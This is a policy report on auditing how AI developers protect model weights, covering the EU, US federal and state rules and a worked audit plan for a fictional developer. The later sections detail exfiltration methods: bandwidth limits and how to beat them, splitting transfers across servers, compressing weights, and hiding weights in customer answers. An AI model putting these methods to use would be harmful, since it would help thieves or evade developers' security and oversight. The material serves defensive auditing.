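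The Commission can also demand documents and information, and in 2026 it asked developers about their security practices. A written answer is still self-reported, but it is stronger evidence than a statement on a website because a misleading answer to a formal request can lead to a fine. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The AI Act describes this power as access to the model, including its source code, so it is unclear whether an expert could search a developer's servers for stray copies of the weights.

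### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", with commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a company that broke its promise to have an outside auditor would risk only embarrassment and the president's displeasure. Because the promise is general, a company could probably keep it by commissioning a narrow audit that did not cover its weights.

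The federal government's testing of AI models is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. These mainly concern what a model could do in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a good result would provide little information about who can copy it. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that reviewing a model isn't meaningful oversight if the review has no consequences. This view may be too harsh for weight security, since a company that learns of an open server has its own reasons to close it, although the public would have no way of knowing whether it had.

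### What developers have promised about their weights

Developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to, and the wording of the 2025 versions varies widely. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 based its recommendations on RAND's security levels. It recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. An auditor could test a claim to meet SL3, but would need to use a lot of judgement. However, Google DeepMind presented the levels as recommendations for the industry collectively, so a developer that fell short of them would not clearly have broken a commitment.

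OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework listed controls for models that reach its "High" level of dangerous capability, including regular validation by third-party auditors and public summaries of the findings. If OpenAI retained this wording in a framework governed by Illinois law, an auditor checking compliance with that framework could ask for the third-party auditors' reports, and missing reports would be a deviation from the framework. The commitment did not specify which servers the third-party auditors would examine or how.

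In its Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, Anthropic promised to protect model weights from theft by most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. The policy provided for sampled audits of controls and independent attack tests, with the findings going to management. Anthropic amended it that month, shortly before announcing that this level of protection was in place. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that the new version excluded insiders who had, or could request, lasting access to systems that process the weights, although they are some of the people best placed to steal them.

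Anthropic may have had good reasons to exclude such insiders, since stopping them is very hard and an honest exclusion is better than a promise the company can't keep. But an auditor who compared Anthropic's defences with its policy in April might have recorded a failure that would no longer have counted as one in June, even if the defences had stayed the same. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy again in February 2026. Illinois will allow such changes if the developer publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material modification. Anyone comparing two annual audits will therefore have to check first whether the framework changed between them.

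### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House in July. It would require an annual audit much like the one in Illinois, which also tests whether developers comply with their own frameworks. But a new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for those frameworks, including for weight security. If the official required a register of copies of the weights, for example, every auditor would have to check for one.

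The bill would also correct several weaknesses of the Illinois law. Auditors would have access to "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information they reasonably need. Any unauthorised access to weights would be a reportable incident, whether or not it hurt anyone. A developer that redacted a published document would have to send the Commerce official an unredacted copy.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would face a second kind of review, in which the reviewer judges whether the framework and the protections are good enough. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body with a federal licence, which would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would still choose the organisation. To discourage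 leniency, the government would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer did not carry out.

This would be an advance, since the first developer in the earlier example, with its 900 readers, could no longer rely on vague wording. But the test in the U.S. House of Representatives bill is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, not whether its defences reach a fixed level. Two organisations could therefore examine the same servers and disagree because one expected the model to cure more diseases.

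The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by the same two members, contained the most direct proposal. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would have required GAO, Congress's audit office, to audit the security measures that protect model weights. GAO would presumably have needed the developers' cooperation, or new powers, to inspect their servers.

### Attempts to override state law

The FRONTIER Act could prevent the Illinois audits from beginning in their present form. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws this provision targets.

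Earlier attempts to override state AI laws had mostly failed or stalled. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. By late November 2026 the administration had produced only that order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. Political pressure has had more effect. A Utah bill requiring public safety plans died in the state senate after the White House wrote to oppose it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

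Supporters of a single federal law argue that differing state rules raise costs, especially for small companies. That argument is weaker for frontier audits, because Illinois's SB 315 applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a federal audit could satisfy it if the state judged the federal requirements at least substantially equivalent. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought the act was harmful overall because it would block state laws for three years.

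After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Trahan released a new outline on 19 November under which the FRONTIER Act would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not yet published the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Someone would then have to decide whether the Illinois audit is stronger or weaker than the federal one. The Illinois audit gives the auditor less access, but it covers some developers that the federal bill would miss, such as one with high revenue and less than $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

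Keith reports that at a panel on 1 December, Schruers doubted that any federal law would be comprehensive, and neither of the other two speakers expected one within a year. One of those two, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce his bill. He said the state's legislators were still deciding whether to require audits and how to keep auditors impartial when they are hired by the companies they audit.

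## The two kinds of audit compared, with a worked plan for model weights

Illinois law lists what a developer's framework must cover but leaves the auditor to work out how to test the protection of the weights. NHS England's audit of UK Biobank is a useful precedent, because health records and model weights are both easy to copy and impossible to recall. The auditor couldn't reuse its method unchanged, though, because UK Biobank exists to share its data, while a developer of closed models intends to keep the weights to itself.

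### Point by point

| | NHS England's audit of UK Biobank | Proposed audit of an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Health records of 500,000 people | The weights of one or more models |
| Intended holders | Thousands of approved researchers | The developer and its cloud hosts |
| Attacker | None named | Named, if the parties agree on one |
| Criteria | Two contracts and UK Biobank's own policies | A published standard or the developer's own framework |
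| Evidence | Interviews, and documents on 25 recipients | Anything from documents to attack tests |
| Independence | The auditor had supplied the data | The developer usually picks and pays the auditor |
| Consequence | A plan of corrections, which the data's supplier checks | A published summary and, under some laws, a fine |

NHS England had more leverage than most auditors, because UK Biobank needed its records. A firm that a developer hires has no such leverage.

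Much of what went wrong at UK Biobank could also happen to an AI developer. Its list of copies of the weights may be incomplete, and it may not check what leaves its data centres through network connections or doors. An auditor will learn more by testing those connections and doors than by reading policies.

Closed model weights have far fewer holders than UK Biobank data. In October 2023 OpenAI said that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary models outside itself and Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. With so few holders, an auditor can examine all of them instead of a sample. An unexpected copy is also easier to judge, because a copy of closed weights that the developer can't account for is a problem wherever it is, whereas a university found with UK Biobank data may be entitled to it.

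A thief who takes 1% of UK Biobank's records has the medical details of 5,000 people, but one who takes 1% of a model's weights probably has nothing that works. RAND cautions that this may change, and that a quarter of the weights might be dangerous in models built from many partly separate "experts". A developer can therefore protect its weights by limiting how much data leaves, whereas UK Biobank has to inspect what is in each file.

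Weights also lose value as better models appear, whereas a medical history can stay sensitive for life. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a theft spread over months or years may deliver a model no longer worth having.

Stolen weights are harder to trace than UK Biobank's records, which carried participant codes. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) recommended a dedicated security team whose work would include searching public websites for participant data. A developer could search for its own weights in the same way, but a gang could run a stolen model on its own computers without advertising it.

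Watermarks could give weights something like participant codes. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, hid a 128-bit code in one layer of a small model, long enough to record when and where the developer made that copy. They could still read the code without error after training the model further, but they did not test whether a thief could remove it on purpose. An investigator would also need to obtain the stolen weights to read the code.

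### One developer and one claim

Alder is a fictional AI developer. Its best model, Alder 4, has a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. Alder wants to tell an insurer that "the weights of Alder 4 were protected against organised criminals from 1 January to 30 June".

The auditor has to start work before January. If Alder hired her in July, she could read the old logs but couldn't attack the defences as they were in March.

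She and Alder first agree on what "organised criminals" means. RAND groups criminal syndicates with insiders at SL3 because defending against either takes a similar investment. The grouping suits this claim, since a gang that can't hack Alder could try bribing someone who works there. A published list of attackers can also help them settle the definition. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) puts organised cybercrime groups, corporate espionage teams and "basic insiders" in scope, but leaves out "sophisticated insiders" and nation-state attackers.

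Even that specific list left room for dispute. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that "corporate espionage teams" must include teams at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's weights, and that Anthropic was probably not protected against them. Commenters replied that the policy put this threat out of scope and that cloud companies were unlikely to have such teams. The post's author disagreed about the scope. Alder and the auditor avoid this argument by writing down that the gang may bribe one person at Alder or a cloud host, but not two people working together, and that no host's management is involved.

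### Finding every copy

Alder gives the auditor a list of 14 places where it keeps the weights. She compares each entry with a record kept by someone other than the team that wrote the list.

| Place | Copies the list may omit | Record to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Training clusters | Checkpoints saved during training | Training logs and the cluster owner's storage bills |
| Long-term storage | Backups and old checkpoints | The storage provider's list of volumes |
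| Machines that serve customers | Compressed versions, machines in spare regions | The deployment system's records and invoices for rented machines |
| Cloud hosts | Automatic duplicates and snapshots | The host's own settings and logs |
| Partners and customers | Custom versions on their premises | Contracts, invoices and delivery records |
| Research servers | Copies that staff made for experiments | Internal network logs and a scan of the disks |
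| Outside evaluators | Copies or accounts left over from finished work | The evaluators' own records |

Research servers deserve the most attention, since staff may have made untracked copies there. RAND wants even an SL2 company to either make such copies impossible or regularly search its network for them.

Developers often split weights across many files, and compressed copies take up much less space, so a search for one-terabyte files would miss many copies. The auditor therefore asks for every folder or storage volume above 100 gigabytes, and Alder's engineers have to explain what each one holds. To test the search, she has a colleague hide ten dummy copies beforehand, some renamed and some compressed.

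### Tests and pass marks

The auditor and Alder agree on the pass marks in December, before either knows the results. Otherwise Alder could argue in July that a four-day delay in noticing a theft had been acceptable all along.

| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Inventory | No real copy missing from Alder's list, and all ten dummy copies found |
| Access | At most 50 people can work directly with the weights and at most 20 can copy them, all with a current need |
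| Approval | Every export of weights in the six months had two approvals before it began |
| Limit on outgoing data | The research and storage networks together send out no more than 1 megabit a second |
| Detection | Staff stop a dummy transfer within 24 hours |
| Attack | Two six-week attempts, one from the internet and one from an engineer's account, fail to remove a usable share of the dummy weights |
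| Records | Access and network logs cover all 181 days |

The figures of 50 and 20 come from RAND's SL3 benchmark, which also requires anyone working directly with the weights to do so on an isolated network. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access, so these figures are audit criteria only because Alder and the auditor adopt them.

The approval test checks a control that Anthropic has described in some detail. An employee who wants access to the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time. The permission then expires automatically. There should be few enough exports that the auditor can compare every one in the network logs with the approvals, without sampling. She also checks the network logs of Alder's cloud hosts, rather than relying on the kind of promise of equivalent controls that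 Anthropic requires from its own hosts.

For the attack test, she borrows one of RAND's stricter rules, that each of the two independent layers of security at SL3 should hold even if the other fails completely. The attackers test each layer as if they had already beaten the other, and Alder fails if either layer does. The test is this strict because a gang may know of a software flaw that defeats one layer before Alder has heard of it.

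The outside team must also know the system well. Under RAND's benchmark, it gets the design, the source code and an employee's login. A real gang might spend a year learning what the team learns from the design and code in a day.

### Testing a limit on outgoing data

Alder 4's weights take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending them out would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

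The slower rate gives the security staff time to react. If they need 24 hours to notice and stop a transfer, a thief sending at 1 megabit a second takes 10.8 gigabytes, about 1% of the file. At 100 megabits a second, the thief would take the whole file in that time. But the limit is not enough without detection. Over the 181 days of the audit period, an undetected thief could send out 1.95 terabytes at 1 megabit a second, nearly two complete copies.

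To test the limit, the auditor makes a terabyte of random numbers and stores them in the same format as the weights. The file is worthless to a thief, and it barely compresses, so equipment along the route can't shrink it and distort her measurements. She puts the file on a research server and tries to send it to a computer she controls outside Alder. Only two managers know about the test.

She measures what arrives at her own computer because Alder's logs might be wrong. If the limit works, no more than 450 megabytes should arrive in an hour. She doesn't need to wait 93 days to confirm the rate, but she leaves the transfer running until somebody stops it or the 24 hours are up.

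On other dates, she tests other ways out, such as the backup system and the servers that fetch software updates. She also asks for a list of every connection exempt from the limit, because a thief could use any one of them to avoid it. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining security work, and Alder probably has some exceptions too.

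Alder could also automate part of the test so that it continues on days when the auditor isn't there. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes software that runs inside the protected systems and repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact an outside computer, a method some specialists call blue-dye testing.

### What a single dummy transfer misses

A thief may use more than one server. If Alder's limit applies to each server separately, 100 servers could each send a hundredth of the weights and finish in 22 hours. Rinberg and colleagues describe a theft split among 10,000 servers as too fast for people to stop. At 1 megabit a second each, those servers would need 13 minutes. The auditor therefore sends pieces of the dummy file from many servers at once and adds up how much arrives.

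A network test will not catch someone carrying the weights out of the building, and a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. For data centres, RAND's SL3 benchmark includes at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every route to the machines, frequent sweeps for intruders and routine sweeps for unauthorised devices. The auditor can test these measures by having a colleague with an ordinary pass try to plug in a marked drive and leave with it.

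Compression is harder to allow for, because nobody knows how small a usable copy of a very large model can be. Existing methods produce copies that can run immediately, but Brown and colleagues point out that a thief could compress the weights much further and recover the lost performance later with some extra training. They estimate that this could make a copy 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss. Their estimate assumes weights stored at 16 bits each, so the same copies would be 8 to 50 times smaller than Alder's 8-bit file.

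| Size of the copy | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second | At 5% of the original file a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte (8 bits per parameter) | 22 hours | 93 days | 20 years |
| 500 gigabytes (4 bits) | 11 hours | 46 days | 10 years |
| 125 gigabytes (1 bit) | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days | 2.5 years |
| 20 gigabytes (0.16 bits) | 27 minutes | 1.9 days | 5 months |

The two smallest sizes are speculative. Brown and colleagues tested their method on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of Alder 4. After they compressed the smaller one to 1.15 bits per parameter and retrained it, its score on a standard multiple-choice exam fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The larger model's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits, though they gave it much less retraining. They think bigger models may be easier to compress, but they base this on how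 closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not on how well the compressed models worked.

RAND recommends setting the limit for a file at least ten times smaller than the real one, to allow for 4-bit copies plus a large margin. For Alder, that would be a 100-gigabyte file, which could be copied out in a little over nine days at 1 megabit a second. Alder would need a limit of about 50 kilobits a second, one-twentieth of that rate, to make an unnoticed theft of the file take longer than the six-month audit period.

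### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

Alder's limit covers its research and storage networks, but the machines that serve customers also hold the weights and must send out much more data. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, 1 megabit a second would be enough for only 360,000 users.

A thief who controls one of these machines could hide pieces of the weights in normal-looking answers sent to the gang's accounts. Brown and colleagues modelled such a theft from a developer with 100 million daily users and a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. They assumed the thief could run 200,000 accounts without attracting attention and hide weights in a tenth of the data in each answer. If users received only text, the theft would take about 16 years by their formula, or six months if the thief first compressed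 the weights 32-fold.

Both thefts would be much easier if each account also received one image a day. The slower one would take 118 days and the faster one less than four. If the chance of detection is 0.1% each day, as Brown and colleagues assume, the developer would have an 11% chance of catching the slower theft and a 0.4% chance of catching the faster one. They say this daily chance depends heavily on the situation, and their model doesn't account for the possibility that a thief who does more is easier to notice.

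Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose a defence in which a separate, trusted server checks the model's output. A language model chooses its words partly at random, but a computer generates that randomness from a starting number called a seed. The trusted server can use the same seed to check whether the model would have chosen the words that were sent. Small hardware differences prevent a perfect match, so the thief can still hide a little data in the mismatches. For a model with 30 billion parameters, they estimate that the check would limit hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic.

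By their calculation, stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. That is longer than Alder's audit period, but a 125-gigabyte copy could be stolen in 25 days. If Alder uses such a check, the auditor should have someone hide data in a set of test answers and see how many the check flags. If Alder has no such check, she has to exclude this kind of theft from her opinion.

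### Published limits

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, which limit how much data can leave the systems holding its weights. It called them experimental and gave no figure. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, which implies that they weren't yet. Anthropic also wrote that it was not claiming "total assurance". Without a figure, an outsider can't calculate how long a theft would take. An auditor could measure the rate and publish it, since a thief who got in would soon discover it anyway.

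RAND has published example limits. At SL3, a server where researchers run their own code on the weights might send out less than 1% of the weights' size a year. At SL4, hardware would limit the combined output of all continuous connections to around 5% a year. For Alder, 5% would be 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second, so the 1-megabit-per-second limit in this plan is nearly 80 times looser. RAND says that setting the threshold accurately needs more research.

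Another RAND suggestion looks too generous for a model of Alder 4's size. It would let each approved researcher take out 1 gigabyte a month and would cap the number of accounts, for example at 50. One researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte, but attackers who had hijacked all 50 accounts could remove it in 20 months, and a 125-gigabyte copy in about ten weeks.

The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about whether to limit outgoing data. Some thought a limit would be extremely useful for preventing theft and need not interfere with legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and very harmful to that work. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests a way to reduce the harm. Text compresses well and weights generally don't, so a developer could compress the model's answers and then set a lower limit. In a stricter design, the most capable model would send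 only a few bits at a time to a weaker model outside, which would write the full answers.

### The narrow audit and the two opinions

Alder could order a much smaller audit of the same claim. Over two weeks, the auditor would interview the head of security and two engineers, read the policies and approvals that Alder gave her, and examine Alder's ISO 27001 certificate for its customer platform. NHS England examined UK Biobank in much the same way, although NHS England at least chose its own sample of files.

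If Alder's limit applied to each server instead of the whole network, the narrow auditor would read "1 megabit a second" in the policy and have no reason to doubt it. She would learn of a stray copy on a research server only if somebody mentioned it. She might find a former employee's open account as readily as the full auditor would, if the documents included a list of accounts. Neither auditor would be likely to discover that somebody had stolen an earlier checkpoint the previous autumn.

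If Alder passed every test in the full plan, this is about the strongest sentence the auditor could sign:

> "We could find 14 copies of Alder 4's weights. From 1 January to 30 June, the defences around all 14 met the agreed criteria for protection against organised criminals, including a gang that had bribed one person. We did not examine earlier thefts, state attackers, collusion between employees, weights hidden in answers to customers or attempts to imitate the model."

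She could add that she had found no sign of theft in the logs, but she still couldn't write that nobody had stolen the weights.

A single bad result could reverse the opinion. If a cloud host's records showed that in March there was a 15th copy on a server that 300 people could read, she would have to report that Alder had not protected the weights to the agreed standard. Deleting the copy in April would improve security from then on, but somebody might already have taken it, so her opinion on the six months would not change.

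The narrow audit would justify a sentence like this:

> "In our interviews and the documents Alder gave us, we found nothing to suggest that its customer platform departed from Alder's own access rules between 1 January and 30 June. However, we tested no controls and did not examine any other place where Alder keeps the weights."

That sentence can't mention organised criminals, because the auditor never checked whether any of the controls would stop them.
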